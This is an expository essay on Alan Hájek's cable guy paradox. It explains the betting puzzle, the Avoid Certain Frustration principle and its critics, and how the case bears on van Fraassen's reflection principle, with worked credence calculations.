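# Hájek's cable guy paradox and the reflection principle

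## The bet on the cable guy's arrival and the argument for the afternoon

The cable guy paradox, which the philosopher Alan Hájek published in the journal *Analysis* in 2005, is a puzzle about rational choice over time. It has produced a small literature in decision theory (the study of choice under uncertainty) and formal epistemology (the mathematical study of rational belief). In the puzzle, a person bets on whether a tradesman will arrive in the morning or in the afternoon. The standard theory of rational choice counts the two bets as equally good. Yet anyone who bets on the morning can know beforehand that she will soon reasonably wish she had bet on the afternoon, while nobody who bets on the afternoon can know that she will come to wish she had bet on the morning. Hájek asked whether that foreknowledge gives her a reason to avoid the morning bet. The case also bears on Bas van Fraassen's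 reflection principle, which ties a person's present opinions to those she expects to hold later.

The argument uses ideas from Bayesian theory, which treats belief as a matter of degree. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks a coin is fair has credence 1/2 in heads. To conditionalize on new evidence is to adopt the credences one already had on the supposition of that evidence. For example, a card player has credence 1/4 that the top card is a heart, and 1/2 on the supposition that it is red. If she glimpses red, she raises her credence in a heart to 1/2. The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by one's credence that it will come about. The usual rule is to pick an option whose expected utility no other option exceeds. If several options tie for the highest, the rule permits any of them.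 Rowbottom and Baumann (2008) include this permission in their statement of the rule in *To Thine Own Self Be Untrue*, and it matters here.

### The bet

A customer is waiting for a technician to install her cable service. She is certain that he will come tomorrow after 8 a.m. and before 4 p.m., but she knows nothing more about the time. So she spreads her credence uniformly over the eight hours, giving 1/8 to each hour and 1/480 to each minute. The puzzle requires only that she does this, even if rationality doesn't compel her to.

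A friend who is keeping her company offers her a bet. She picks half of the day, and if the cable guy arrives in that half, the friend pays her $10; otherwise she pays the friend $10. The halves are (8, 12] and (12, 4), where a round bracket excludes the endpoint and a square bracket includes it. An arrival at exactly noon therefore counts as morning, though both parties give that event probability 0. MORNING is the proposition that he comes in the first interval, and AFTERNOON is the proposition that he comes in the second. Before 8 a.m. her credence in each is 1/2, so if only money matters, each bet has an expected utility of ½ × $10 − ½ × $10, which is zero.

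The round bracket at 8 matters more than the one at noon. It means the cable guy cannot come at exactly 8, so however early he comes, there is a stretch of time after 8 in which he could have come but did not. This stretch has no first moment, so neither does any regret that fills it. If the window included 8:00, he could arrive at that moment, though with probability 0, and a morning bettor would then win without having waited at all.

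The customer also has to keep watch. Restall (2006) pointed out in *On the Cable Guy Paradox* that the two friends might go out, leave someone else to mind the house and return after 4 p.m. They would then never know, at any time after 8, that the cable guy had not yet come, so the morning bettor would have no grounds for second thoughts. The cable guy might also break his promise and arrive early. Restall concluded that the bettor cannot really be certain of regret, though he reported that he had persuaded nobody else. This is a fair worry about any actual customer, but Hájek can base the puzzle on one who is certain of the promised hours and certain that she will sit by the door.

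### What waiting does to the odds

Suppose it is some time *t* in the morning and nobody has rung the bell. Let *r* be the fraction of the morning that has gone by, so that *r* is 0 at 8 a.m. and 1 at noon. Before 8, her credence that he would still be on his way at *t* was 1 − *r*/2, since the elapsed part of the morning held *r*/2 of the total. Her credence that he would come after *t* but still in the morning was (1 − *r*)/2. Conditionalizing on his absence means dividing the second figure by the first, and the halves cancel:

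credence in MORNING at *t*, if he has not come = (1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*)

Kierland, Monton and Ruhmkorff (2008), in *Avoiding Certain Frustration, Reflection, and the Cable Guy Paradox*, reach the same formula by looking at the time that remains. When a fraction *r* of the morning has passed, 1 − *r* of the morning and the whole afternoon are left, which is 2 − *r* mornings in total. Her credence in MORNING is the morning's share of that time, (1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*), which is less than 1/2 for any *r* above 0.

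| Time, with no arrival yet | *r* | Credence in MORNING | Worth of the morning bet | Chance, judged before 8, of waiting this long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | 1/240 | 239/479 | −$0.02 | 479/480 |
| 9 a.m. | 1/4 | 3/7 | −$1.43 | 7/8 |
| 10 a.m. | 1/2 | 1/3 | −$3.33 | 3/4 |
| 11 a.m. | 3/4 | 1/5 | −$6.00 | 5/8 |
| Noon | 1 | 0 | −$10.00 | 1/2 |

The money column shows each bet's expected utility, recalculated every hour. If the cable guy hasn't arrived by 9 a.m., the morning bettor has a 3/7 chance of winning $10 and a 4/7 chance of losing it, so her bet is worth about −$1.43. The afternoon bet, which she could have made for the same stake, is worth about +$1.43. If he then arrives before noon, her credence in MORNING rises to 1 and she no longer wishes she had bet on the afternoon.

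So the morning bettor is certain to spend some time preferring the bet she did not make. She may still win. If the cable guy arrives at five past eight, she collects her $10 after five minutes of slight regret. The afternoon bettor's credence in AFTERNOON rises as she waits through the morning, to 4/7 at nine, 2/3 at ten and 4/5 at eleven. She comes to prefer the morning bet only if the cable guy arrives in the morning, and the chance of that is 1/2. If noon passes without him, she has won and never regrets her bet.

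"Regret" and "frustration" are slightly misleading words for a changed preference between bets. A rational person with the bettor's later evidence would, if asked, take the afternoon bet over the morning one. So it doesn't matter that the cable guy might come a picosecond after eight, too soon for anyone to feel or wish anything. Hájek sets aside "the disutility of the pain of regretting your choice", a phrase Rowbottom and Baumann quote from his page 114. If the bettor minded that pain, it would count against betting on the morning, so ordinary expected utility would favour the afternoon and nobody would see a paradox.

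### Avoiding certain frustration

Turning the asymmetry into advice about how to bet requires a principle that links choice to foreseen regret. Hájek calls his Avoid Certain Frustration (ACF). It says that when you have two options, you should not take one of them if you are sure, when choosing, that "a rational future self of yours" will wish you had taken the other, "unless both your options have this property" (Hájek, p. 114, quoted in Sesardić 2018, *Avoid Certain Frustration*).

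The principle is plausible because the later self is still sane, has the same aims as the earlier self, and has all of the earlier self's information and more. It is hard to see why one would act against the known verdict of such a person. The argument for the afternoon uses ACF as follows.

1. The cable guy will come after 8 a.m., so some of the morning will pass before he does.
2. The bettor will notice it passing and will conditionalize, so for a while her credence in MORNING will be below 1/2.
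3. At even money, a rational person whose credence in MORNING is below 1/2 prefers the afternoon bet.
4. The bettor knows all this before 8, so if she bets on the morning she is certain that a rational future self will prefer that she had bet on the afternoon.
5. If she bets on the afternoon she has no corresponding certainty, because the cable guy may well not come in the morning.
6. By ACF, then, she should not bet on the morning.

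The second step assumes the bettor is sure that she has adopted a Bayesian policy for updating and will stick to it. Rowbottom and Baumann say Hájek left this assumption tacit. Without that certainty, she could not predict how her credence will change, or even that it will. Given this assumption and the stipulations of the story, the first five steps are hard to fault, and most of the dispute has been over ACF.

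The conclusion contradicts the expected utility rule, which permits either bet. In this example, ACF behaves like a tie-breaker, a rule to consult only when expected utilities are equal. Suppose the friend adds a dime to the prize for a morning win. The morning bet now has the higher expected utility, and it stays better for a little over a minute after 8, until enough of the morning has passed to cancel the advantage. There is about one chance in 400 that the cable guy arrives within that time, so regret is no longer certain and ACF no longer applies. But treating ACF as a tie-breaker does not fully reconcile it with the expected utility rule, because that rule counts both choices as fully rational in a tie, while ACF counts one of them as a mistake.

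ACF requires that the frustration be certain because a principle against merely possible regret would condemn both sides of a bet on a fair coin. Someone who bets on heads will wish she had bet on tails if the coin lands tails. As Kierland and colleagues relate, Hájek uses such a case to show that people often act rationally and still frustrate their future selves, simply because they don't know how things will go. The morning bettor differs from the coin bettor because she will regret her bet whether she is going to win or lose.

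The closing clause deals with cases where regret seems certain whatever one does. Hájek's example is the two-envelope puzzle, in which one of two sealed envelopes holds twice as much money as the other and a person picks one. If she finds $20, the other envelope holds either $40 or $10. If she thinks these equally likely, its expected content is $25, so she wishes she had picked it. The same reasoning seems to apply whatever sum she finds and whichever envelope she picks. Without the clause, ACF would rule out both envelopes and leave her no permissible choice. Kierland and colleagues doubt that such a situation is possible, since regret is a comparison and it is odd for each of two options to be worse than the other. If they are right, the clause is unnecessary but harmless.

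Even the restriction to two options matters. Restall reports an example from Lloyd Humberstone about a person who bets a certain sum on a horse in the Melbourne Cup. If the horse loses, she will regret having bet; if it wins, she will regret not having bet more. She is certain to regret her choice, yet it is not obviously irrational. But she has at least three options (no bet, this bet, or a bigger bet), and she is not certain which alternative she will come to prefer. With only two options, a person who is certain she will regret her choice knows she will wish she had taken the other one.

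Hájek also discusses a related principle, Avoid Self-Undermining Choices, under which one should not make a self-undermining choice if one can avoid it (p. 116). The condition "if one can avoid it" serves the same purpose as the "unless both" clause in ACF. Hájek concentrates on ACF, and Rowbottom and Baumann see no fundamentally different paradox in the variant.

### Hájek's verdict

Hájek concludes that the two bets are equally rational and that ACF, though appealing, is false. His reason, which Rowbottom and Baumann report from page 118, is that the morning bettor cannot "specify appropriately" the future self whose preference is supposed to count. She knows that there will be such a self, but for any particular time after 8 that she names, the cable guy may already have come, and then her self at that time will be delighted with the morning bet. The chance of this is 1/8 for nine o'clock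 and 1/480 for a minute past eight, and it is never zero.

Suppose instead that the bettor were certain before betting that at a particular time, say 8:30, she would be regretting a bet on the morning. Since she will know of the arrival as soon as it happens, she would already have to be certain that the cable guy was not coming before 8:30. Her credence in MORNING would then be 7/15, and the afternoon would be the better bet by expected utility alone. Rowbottom and Baumann, who point out this equivalence, think it leaves Hájek's diagnosis of ACF incomplete at best.

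On the same page, Hájek grants that "this much of a paradox still remains": it is rational to bet on the morning while knowing that some future self, "very much like you now but better informed", will wish one had not. He seems to have continued to find this strange. In later correspondence with Sesardić, he defended the reasoning behind ACF as plausible at first sight but held that one must reject it, which he found surprising.

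## Should you avoid a choice that you are certain to regret?

Hájek's critics mostly agree with him that ACF is false. Kierland and colleagues, Rowbottom and Baumann, and Sesardić all reject the principle as he worded it, each for a different reason. Restall also rejects it, but doubts that the cable guy gives grounds for doing so. Williams's *Why We Should Have No Time for the Cable Guy Paradox* responded to the puzzle in 2005, the year Hájek published it, and Weintraub's *A solution to the Cable Guy paradox* (2009) rebuts the argument for the afternoon.

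Foreseen regret is often a good guide. Someone who knows she will wish next week that she had bought the refundable ticket should probably buy it now. An explanation of what ACF gets wrong should be consistent with that sort of advice.

### Certain and nearly certain regret

ACF applies only when regret is certain. Kierland and colleagues consider a principle with a weaker condition, which forbids an option if one is *nearly* certain to regret it, where "nearly" can be as close to certainty as one likes. They then let the cable guy come slightly before 8, say at any time after 7:59. The window is now 481 minutes long, and 241 of those minutes are in the morning, so the morning bet wins with probability 241/481 and is worth about two cents, which makes it the better bet. Yet the bettor will come to regret it unless the cable guy arrives in the first minute, so the chance of regret is 480/481.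 The morning bet is still better however short the extra time is. Kierland and colleagues conclude that near certainty of regret is no reason to avoid a bet, and it is hard to see why the last step to certainty should reverse the advice.

They admit that the gap between certainty and near certainty sometimes matters. A tiny chance of winning can make a lottery ticket worth its price if the prize is big enough. But the ticket stops being worth buying when the chance of losing reaches a point slightly below 1, which depends on the number of tickets, the prize and the buyer's use for money, whereas ACF would need a special jump at exactly 1.

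The weaker principle, which keeps Hájek's "unless both" clause, does not in fact forbid the morning bet in their example. With the window open a minute early, someone who bets on the afternoon is also certain of regret, because until 8 a.m. she would rather have the longer half of the day. Both bets therefore bring regret that is at least nearly certain. The argument works better against ACF directly. In the longer window only the afternoon bet brings *certain* regret, so ACF favours the morning. It does so however short the extra time is, but switches to the afternoon when there is no extra time.

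A defender could answer that every tie-breaker jumps in this way. A shopper who takes the left-hand apple when two are equally good will switch to the right-hand one as soon as it is slightly better. The defender would be right that the jump does not refute ACF, but it does weaken the case for the principle. That case was supposed to rest on the authority of a better-informed self, and that self's known verdict can't carry much weight if an extra picosecond of morning outweighs it.

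Restall doubts that the bettor can be certain of regret. In a stranger case than the friends' day out, he imagines that the friend mugs him and puts him in a cupboard while a camera films the front door. After 4 p.m. the friend lets him out and plays the recording backwards, so for a while he prefers the morning bet. A bettor who is certain that she will sit by the door can rule this out too. Kierland and colleagues defend a similar idealisation. They say that no actual person can feel a regret that has no first moment, but that ACF is a claim about all possible rational agents, so a counterexample can involve an agent without human limits.

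Even if Restall's doubt were right, it would not help ACF much. If real people are never quite certain of future regret, the principle never applies to them, and near certainty is not enough.

### The order in which the evidence arrives

The reversed recording raises a more serious difficulty, which Rowbottom and Baumann developed with an alarm clock. The customer will be away tomorrow and leaves her keys with a neighbour. At 7:30 the next morning, the neighbour will hand her a clock that sounds exactly 24 hours after the cable guy's arrival. From 8 o'clock, the clock's silence will affect her credences just as the doorbell's silence did in the original story. If she bets on the morning, she is certain to regret it for a while. The cable guy will already have come and gone, but only her credences matter here, so ACF again favours the afternoon.

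Now suppose the clock runs backwards from 4 p.m. to 8 a.m. and sounds when it shows the time at which he came. If it reaches 3 p.m. without sounding, three hours of the afternoon and four of the morning remain, and her credence in AFTERNOON has fallen to 3/7. She is now certain to regret a bet on the afternoon and not certain to regret a bet on the morning, so ACF favours the morning. Only the clock's direction has changed, and that has no bearing on when the cable guy came.

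In another variant, a friend makes the bet against you, and you then choose which way the clock will run. If he bets on the morning, you can run it forwards, and if he bets on the afternoon, you can run it backwards. Either way, you make his frustration certain without improving your chance of winning his money.

A defender of ACF might accept all this and say that the advice should depend on the order of the evidence, because the principle concerns regret and the order determines who will regret what. But then it is unclear what the bettor gains by following the advice. It doesn't change her chance of winning, and Hájek has already set aside the pain of regret.

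Rowbottom and Baumann explain the failure by asking whether the bettor's change of mind will be "in vain". Someone who bets on the morning is certain to change her mind. The change is in vain if MORNING is true, because the bet she wishes she had made would have lost, but not if MORNING is false. She gives each possibility probability 1/2, so the change of mind she foresees doesn't indicate which bet will win.

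They add a case in which she is certain today that the cable guy will come in the morning, but also that she will forget this overnight without noticing. She knows that tomorrow she will reasonably wish she had bet on the afternoon, and that this wish will be in vain. She should obviously bet on the morning. They concede that the case is imperfect, since ACF draws its appeal from cases in which the later self knows everything the earlier one knew and more. But they reply that more evidence need not lead to a correct decision, citing Keynes, who wrote in 1921 that an argument resting on more evidence is not thereby "more likely to be right".

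This reply understates the value of evidence. Suppose the friend let the bettor delay her choice until 9 a.m., still at even money. There is a 1/8 chance that the cable guy would already have come, in which case she would pick the morning and win $10. There is a 7/8 chance that she would still be waiting, in which case she would pick the afternoon, a bet then worth about $1.43. The option to wait is therefore worth $2.50 to her, whereas either bet made now is worth nothing. She would choose better on average at 9 a.m. because she would follow her preference at that time whichever way it went, including the one time in eight when it favoured the morning. ACF takes into account only the preference she is certain to have at some point, while she is waiting, and not the one she may have once the cable guy arrives.

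Rowbottom and Baumann also describe evidence that should change the bet. Suppose the customer expects to learn that the cable guy has a greater propensity to come in the afternoon, perhaps because the morning traffic will be terrible. Then she should switch to the afternoon before she learns the details. Over many such days, agreeing with her future self would win her more bets. In the original story, someone who bets on the morning a hundred times will have regrets every time but still win about fifty.

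The contrast is right, but the "in vain" diagnosis explains less than it seems to. The chance that the customer's change of mind will be in vain is just her present credence in MORNING. If she expects a morning traffic jam, that credence is already below 1/2, and expected utility alone would favor the afternoon. So the diagnosis relies on the assumption that present credence should settle the matter, which a defender of ACF disputes. A fuller answer has to explain why the certainty of future regret does not change that credence.

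### Tiny regrets and large ones

Sesardić considers the size of the regret. He alters the two bets by swapping the first trillionth of a second of the morning with that of the afternoon. Bet W then wins if the cable guy arrives in the first trillionth of a second of the morning or in the afternoon after its first trillionth of a second, and Bet G wins if he arrives at any other time in the eight hours. Each bet still covers exactly four hours, so their expected utilities are equal.

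The Avoid Certain Frustration principle (ACF) favours G. At the start, some of W's time will certainly pass without an arrival, so anyone who bet on W is certain to feel regret. But after two trillionths of a second, G has lost more time than W, and anyone who bet on G then has the regret instead. They avoid it only if the cable guy comes within those two trillionths of a second, a chance of about seven in a hundred million billion. Sesardić sees nothing obviously irrational in choosing W over G, since W's regret is certain but momentary, while G's comes later and can be made as close to certain as one likes.

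Hájek replied that the example only strengthens the paradoxical reasoning, although he does not ultimately endorse that reasoning. Someone who bets on G will certainly be glad for a moment and will only very probably be frustrated, while someone who bets on W will certainly be frustrated and will only very probably be glad. There are now two reasons to prefer G, the certainty of gladness and the chance of avoiding frustration, where the original argument gave one.

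However, the two reasons are the same, because when there are only two bets, regretting W and being glad of G are the same preference. This is also true in the original story, where anyone who bets on the afternoon is certain to be glad of that bet as the morning passes.

Sesardić replies that Hájek's comparison would work only if the certain and the probable frustrations were the same size. The certain regret over W lowers the value of the bet by less than a millionth of a billionth of a dollar. The regret over G can grow all morning, and by nine o'clock the bet is worth about −$1.43. He argues that W looks better if size matters, but he offers this only to make ACF less compelling and does not defend W as the right choice.

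He is right not to, because his comparison includes the frustration of waiting but leaves out the moment when the bell rings. A person who has bet on W may be pleased at ten o'clock to have a 2/3 chance of winning, then suddenly lose the bet when the cable guy arrives. When those sudden losses are included, neither bet is better than the other.

### Expected future gladness

Kierland and colleagues turned this kind of accounting into a principle. They measure regret over an option by how much higher the other option's expected utility is, given what the person knows at the time. They measure gladness by how much lower it is. If the cable guy hasn't come by 9 a.m., a morning bettor's bet is worth −$1.43 and the afternoon bet is worth +$1.43, so she regrets her choice by $2.86. If he has come, she is glad by $20, since she has won $10 and would otherwise have lost $10.

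Her expected future gladness is the average of these amounts, weighted by her present credences. The table gives the calculation for a bet on the morning.

| Time | Chance he has come | Gladness if he has | Chance she is still waiting | Gladness if she is | Expected gladness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | 1/480 | +$20 | 479/480 | −$0.04 | 0 |
| 9 a.m. | 1/8 | +$20 | 7/8 | −$2.86 | 0 |
| 10 a.m. | 1/4 | +$20 | 3/4 | −$6.67 | 0 |
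| 11 a.m. | 3/8 | +$20 | 5/8 | −$12.00 | 0 |
| Noon | 1/2 | +$20 | 1/2 | −$20.00 | 0 |

At 8:01 you will almost certainly regret the bet, but only by about four cents, and a 1 in 480 chance of being glad by $20 exactly balances that regret. Larger regrets are less likely. A regret that is sure to come therefore need not count against the bet.

In place of ACF, Kierland and colleagues propose that one should not choose an option whose expected future gladness is negative. They would apply the test at the end of the day, when the person knows as much as she ever will about the outcome, but they note that other times give equivalent principles. The result always agrees with expected utility. For options O and O′ and any later time *t*,

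expected gladness about O at *t* = average of [EU*ₜ*(O) − EU*ₜ*(O′)] = EU(O) − EU(O′)

Here EU is expected utility now and EU*ₜ* is expected utility at *t*. The second step holds because the present expectation of someone who conditionalizes is the average of the expectations she may have later. Kierland and colleagues find it "disappointing" in one way that regret, properly measured, adds nothing to the ordinary calculation. But an option that someone expects to regret on balance is already the worse option, which explains why foreseen regret so often seems to be a good reason to avoid it.

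### Known amounts and known times

Hájek's own explanation was that the bettor cannot name a time at which she is sure to have regrets. Kierland and colleagues think it matters more that she cannot name an amount of regret she is sure to have. Suppose God, whom you trust completely, tells you that you will regret a choice by a specific amount, but not when. They hold that this should guide you now. If God instead tells you when you will regret it, but you can infer nothing about the amount, they hold that this should not guide you at all. The amount may be as small as you like, so any reluctance you adopt might be too great by an arbitrarily large proportion. In the cable guy case, no amount of regret is certain, however small, because the cable guy may come before the regret has grown that large.

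Pruss (2023), in *Cable Guy and van Fraassen's Reflection Principle*, gives a case that seems to support them. The customer is abroad all day while a camera films her front door. In the evening an associate plays her the film, starting it less than a second before 6 p.m., at a moment chosen so that the cable guy has not yet appeared at exactly 6. She cannot see a clock. She knows in advance that at 6 p.m. she will have watched a little film with no cable guy in it, and so will prefer the afternoon bet, though she can't tell by how much. The two bets are still equally good, even though she knows when she would regret the morning bet.

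But the case depends on the bettor having no clock. If she could tell when 6 o'clock came, the length of film she had seen by then would be a clue to when the cable guy arrived, and she could no longer be sure of preferring the afternoon. If someone will recognise the time when it comes, certain regret at that time does count against an option, even if she cannot say how large the regret will be. Every amount she thinks possible is negative, so the average is too, and by Kierland and colleagues' own equation the option is already worse. Their argument about proportion shows that she may not know how much to pay to avoid it, but not that she should be indifferent. They could insist that she has no credences about the amount, but then their principle would not apply to her either.

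So they are wrong to give the known amount priority. Either a known amount or a known and recognisable time would be enough to make certain regret a reason to avoid a choice, but the cable guy's customer has neither.

### Regret at the end

A simpler amendment still rules out choices that one is certain to regret, but counts only *final* regret. *Avoiding regrets* (Pruss 2023) credits the suggestion to Clare Pruss. People often take on something onerous, such as volunteer work, knowing that they will regret it while they are doing it but be glad afterwards. The morning bettor is certain to regret her bet at some point, but half the time she ends the day pleased with it, so the amended principle permits the bet.

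This is close to Kierland and colleagues' choice of the end of the day, without the amounts, and it is a much weaker principle than ACF. If the bettor will know the outcome by the end, she can be certain of regretting her choice then only if the other option pays more whatever happens. Rejecting the worse option in such a case is the rule of dominance, which hardly anyone disputes when the choice has no influence on the outcome. The amended principle doesn't apply to an ordinary gamble, in which either side may win.

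A separate debate about attitudes to time has produced a similar proposal. Greene and Sullivan argued in 2015 that it is irrational to prefer pleasures to be in the future rather than the past. *Future Bias and Regret*, by Bnefsi, recounts their example of Jack, who wins a free restaurant meal and can have it on any night of the week. If he has it on Monday, then on Tuesday he will wish it were still to come, so to avoid regret he must put it off to the last possible night. Bnefsi answers that once the week is over Jack no longer has any reason to mind which night he chose, and that only permanent regret is worth avoiding. The bettor's regret differs from Jack's because it comes from learning more rather than from a change in what she wants, and it may turn out to be permanent. Greene and Sullivan's principle doesn't cover her in any case. It permits people with full information to avoid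 an option they know they will regret in favour of one they know they will never regret, and she doesn't know that she will never regret choosing the afternoon.

Pruss (2025), in *An immediate regret principle*, considers regret that arises as soon as one learns what one has decided. On this principle, a decision is irrational if merely learning that one has made it makes it rational to regret it. The cable guy's customer learns nothing about his arrival from her own decision, so the principle permits either bet. Pruss is inclined to think the principle is false because of a case in which someone has probably put the money in whichever box one doesn't take. His weaker version is that learning one has *rationally* made a decision never immediately requires one to regret it.

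## Does the case refute van Fraassen's reflection principle?

Both sides of the dispute over ACF assumed that the customer's present credence in MORNING should be 1/2. But she knows that she will soon be better informed and think MORNING less likely than that. Perhaps she should lower her credence now, in which case expected utility alone would favor the afternoon bet. Van Fraassen's reflection principle seems to support this step.

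He proposed the principle in 1984, in *Belief and the Will*. Let P_now be a person's present credences and P_t the credences she will have at a later time *t*. Then for every proposition X and every number *x*,

P_now(X | P_t(X) = *x*) = *x*

The vertical bar means "on the supposition that". For example, on the supposition that your credence in rain will be 0.8 at noon tomorrow, your credence in rain should be 0.8 now. If you are certain what your credence will be at noon, you should adopt it now.

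The reflection principle is too strong as a rule for everybody. A dinner guest who expects that, after a bottle of wine, he will feel sure he can drive home should not feel sure of it beforehand. You can also be certain that you ate a croissant this morning while knowing that in a year you will have forgotten and will think it unlikely that you had one on this date. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, discusses both kinds of case and defends the principle without amending it, partly by denying that what a badly impaired person says is really her opinion. Others restrict the principle. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, requires it only of agents who are certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence, and Kierland and colleagues limit it to ideal agents who conditionalize and never lose information.

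The cable guy's customer meets all these conditions, which is why her case seems to threaten the reflection principle. She is certain that her credence in MORNING will fall below 1/2, even though 1/2 is the right credence for her to have now, and neither drink nor a bad memory explains the mismatch.

### The average at a named time

Hájek answered that Reflection, unlike ACF, concerns a particular time. To apply the formula, one has to replace *t* with a time such as 9 a.m., and the fall is not certain at any such time.

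That answer shows only that Reflection permits a credence of 1/2. Kierland and colleagues show that it requires one. At 9 a.m. the customer's credence in MORNING will be 1 if the cable guy has come, which has a chance of 1/8, and 3/7 if he has not, which has a chance of 7/8. Reflection fixes her present credence on each of these suppositions, so her credence overall must be their weighted average:

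1/8 × 1 + 7/8 × 3/7 = 1/8 + 3/8 = 1/2

The same holds for any other time in the morning. When a fraction *r* of the morning has gone, her credence will be 1 with chance *r*/2, and otherwise it will be (1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*), the figure that comes from conditionalizing on his absence. So the average is

*r*/2 × 1 + (1 − *r*/2) × (1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*) = *r*/2 + (1 − *r*)/2 = 1/2

After noon she will be certain one way or the other, with equal chances, so the average is again 1/2. Pruss (2015), in *Van Fraassen's reflection principle*, explains this using martingales, quantities whose expected future value always equals their present value. The credence of someone who conditionalizes is a martingale, and he treats Reflection as a special case of this.

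Van Fraassen argues that a customer who conditionalizes will satisfy Reflection. By 9 a.m. she will have exactly one of many possible bodies of evidence. She may have learned that the cable guy came at 8:10, or at 8:47, or at some other moment, or that he has not come yet. These possibilities form a partition, meaning that they exclude one another and leave nothing out. By the probability calculus, her credence in MORNING now must be a weighted average of her credences conditional on each possible body of evidence, and those are the credences she will adopt. So no case like this could make her violate Reflection at 9 a.m., provided that she knows what time it is.

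Van Fraassen first defended Reflection with a Dutch strategy argument, which relies on bets that guarantee a loss. By 1995 he preferred the example of a weather forecaster who announces at 6 p.m. that there is a 50% chance of rain, although his procedures guarantee that his 8 a.m. update will be below 20% whatever data come in overnight. That forecaster's procedures are clearly flawed. The customer is more like a forecaster who usually lowers his forecast a little and occasionally raises it to 100%.

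### When the time is left open

Kierland and colleagues accept Hájek's answer as technically correct but think that it puts the weight in the wrong place. Suppose God tells you that at time *t*₁ your credence in some proposition will be 0.6. By Reflection you should adopt 0.6 now. If God says instead that you will have this credence either at *t*₁ or at *t*₂, Reflection no longer obliges you to adopt it, because there is no one time at which you are certain to have it. They find this difference unreasonable, however many times God adds to the list, and propose Quantified Reflection:

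P_now(X | at some future time *t*, P_t(X) = *x*) = *x*

This principle still mentions a particular credence, and the customer is not certain that she will ever have any particular credence below 1/2. She will have a credence of 3/7 at some time only if the cable guy has not come by nine, and on that supposition 3/7 is the right credence for her to have now. She can be certain only that her credence will at some time lie in the range [0, 1/2), which includes 0 but not 1/2.

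Kierland and colleagues argue that lowering her credence even slightly might go too far. If she lowered it to 0.49, for example, there would be about a 2% chance that the cable guy would arrive within roughly the first nine minutes, before waiting would have lowered her credence that far.

They also consider ranges of credence. Van Fraassen's General Reflection Principle of 1995 requires a person's present opinion to lie within the range of opinions she may hold at a given later time. For 9 a.m. that range runs from 3/7 to 1, so the customer satisfies the principle. Kierland and colleagues extend it to unspecified times, but only for closed ranges, which include both endpoints. If the principle also applied to the range [0, 1/2), the customer's credence of 1/2 would be irrational, because she is certain that her credence will at some time fall in that range. Under the closed version, her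 present credence may be an endpoint of the range, as 1/2 is here, but it may not lie outside it. Someone with credence 0.5 in a proposition would therefore be incoherent if she were certain that her credence would at some time be below 0.4.

Van Fraassen states his principle for a given time, and his range already includes its limits. On the standard axioms, a present credence cannot fall just outside an open range of possible credences at a specified time. If every credence the customer might have at 9 a.m. were below 1/2, the average would be below 1/2 as well. Kierland and colleagues say that a present credence may fall just outside an open range whether or not the time is specified, which is wrong for a specified time.

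The difference arises because there is no first moment at which the customer's credence in MORNING is below 1/2. Her credence starts to fall at 8 a.m., when it is still exactly 1/2. There is, however, a first moment at which it is 3/7. She will recognise that moment when it comes, because she knows her own credences, so she can treat it like a time on the clock. This is why Quantified Reflection works. A closed range works too, because there is a first moment at which her credence enters it.

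If she looked at the door only once a minute, there could be a first moment when her credence fell, but she could not be certain of one, since there is a 1/480 chance that she would find the cable guy there at her first look. Pruss proves more generally that someone who updates at separate moments, with only finitely many updates before any given time, can never be certain that her credence will at some point be lower than it is now. His proof uses Doob's optional sampling theorem, which extends the averaging rule to moments picked out by an instruction such as "stop when your credence first falls".

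All this assumes that the customer always knows her own credences. Michael Rescorla has examined Reflection under weaker assumptions about self-knowledge, and van Fraassen (2023) discusses that work in *Reflection and conditionalization*.

### Halfway through the wait

Some moments are impossible to recognise when they come, such as the moment halfway between 8 a.m. and the cable guy's arrival. That moment is 9 a.m. if he comes at ten and 11 a.m. if he comes at two. Because he comes before four, the halfway moment is always before noon, and by definition he has not yet come. So the customer's credence in MORNING at that moment is certain to be below 1/2.

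Its average is easy to find. Let *u* be the fraction of the eight hours that passes before he comes. At the halfway moment, the same fraction *u* of the four-hour morning has gone, so her credence in MORNING will be (1 − *u*)/(2 − *u*). Since *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1,

average credence at the halfway moment = ∫₀¹ (1 − *u*)/(2 − *u*) d*u* = 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.31

If "the halfway moment" could replace *t* in the formula, the customer would have to lower her credence in MORNING to 0.31 before the day had begun, which is absurd. The substitution also gives the wrong conditional credence. Suppose that her credence in MORNING at the halfway moment will be above 1/3. Then the halfway moment comes before 10 a.m., so the cable guy comes before noon, and on that supposition she should be certain of MORNING. But Reflection would require a credence between 1/3 and 1/2.

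The halfway self has forgotten nothing and has conditionalized correctly, but she doesn't know she is halfway. *Stopping to Reflect* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane 2004), which Hájek cites for his own answer, gives the condition she fails to meet. Either the later time must be a stopping time, which one can recognise when it comes from the evidence one has by then, or learning that it has come must make no difference to one's credence in the proposition at issue. For someone with a clock, 9 a.m. and the moment when the doorbell rings are both stopping times, but the halfway moment is not. Learning that it had come would also change the customer's credence. If somebody told her at nine that she was halfway through her wait, she would know that the cable guy was coming at ten.

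Schervish and colleagues were replying to Frank Arntzenius, who had published several apparent counterexamples to Reflection. In one of them, which he credits to John Collins, you are alone in a room with two clocks, one showing 6:30 p.m. and the other 7:30 p.m. One of them is right, but you have no idea which. Somebody has tossed a fair coin and will switch off your light at midnight if it landed heads. At 11:30 p.m. the light will certainly still be on. If the clock that is ahead is right, neither clock will have reached midnight by then, and your credence in heads will still be 1/2. If the clock that is behind is right, the other will have passed midnight with the light on, which is some evidence of tails, and your credence in heads will be 1/3. The average is 5/12, but your credence now should be 1/2. So Reflection can fail even for a precise time of day if you can't tell when that time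 has come. Requiring that you can tell improves on Hájek's answer, which asked only for a particular time.

Several epistemologists have concluded more generally that whether one should defer to a future self depends on how that self is described. Some of them count the cable guy case as a counterexample to Reflection as usually stated, and they repair the principle by restricting it to certain descriptions. Suppose that the cable guy will in fact come at ten. Then the customer's self at 9 a.m. is also her self at the halfway moment, and that self has a credence of 3/7 in MORNING. The customer should defer to that self as "me at 9 a.m." but not as "me at the halfway moment". If she learned now that the cable guy will not have come by nine, her credence in MORNING would drop to 3/7. If she also learned that this is the evidence she will have at the halfway moment, it would rise to 1. The repaired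 principle requires her to defer to a future self under a given description only if that self will know that her evidence is the evidence of the self so described.

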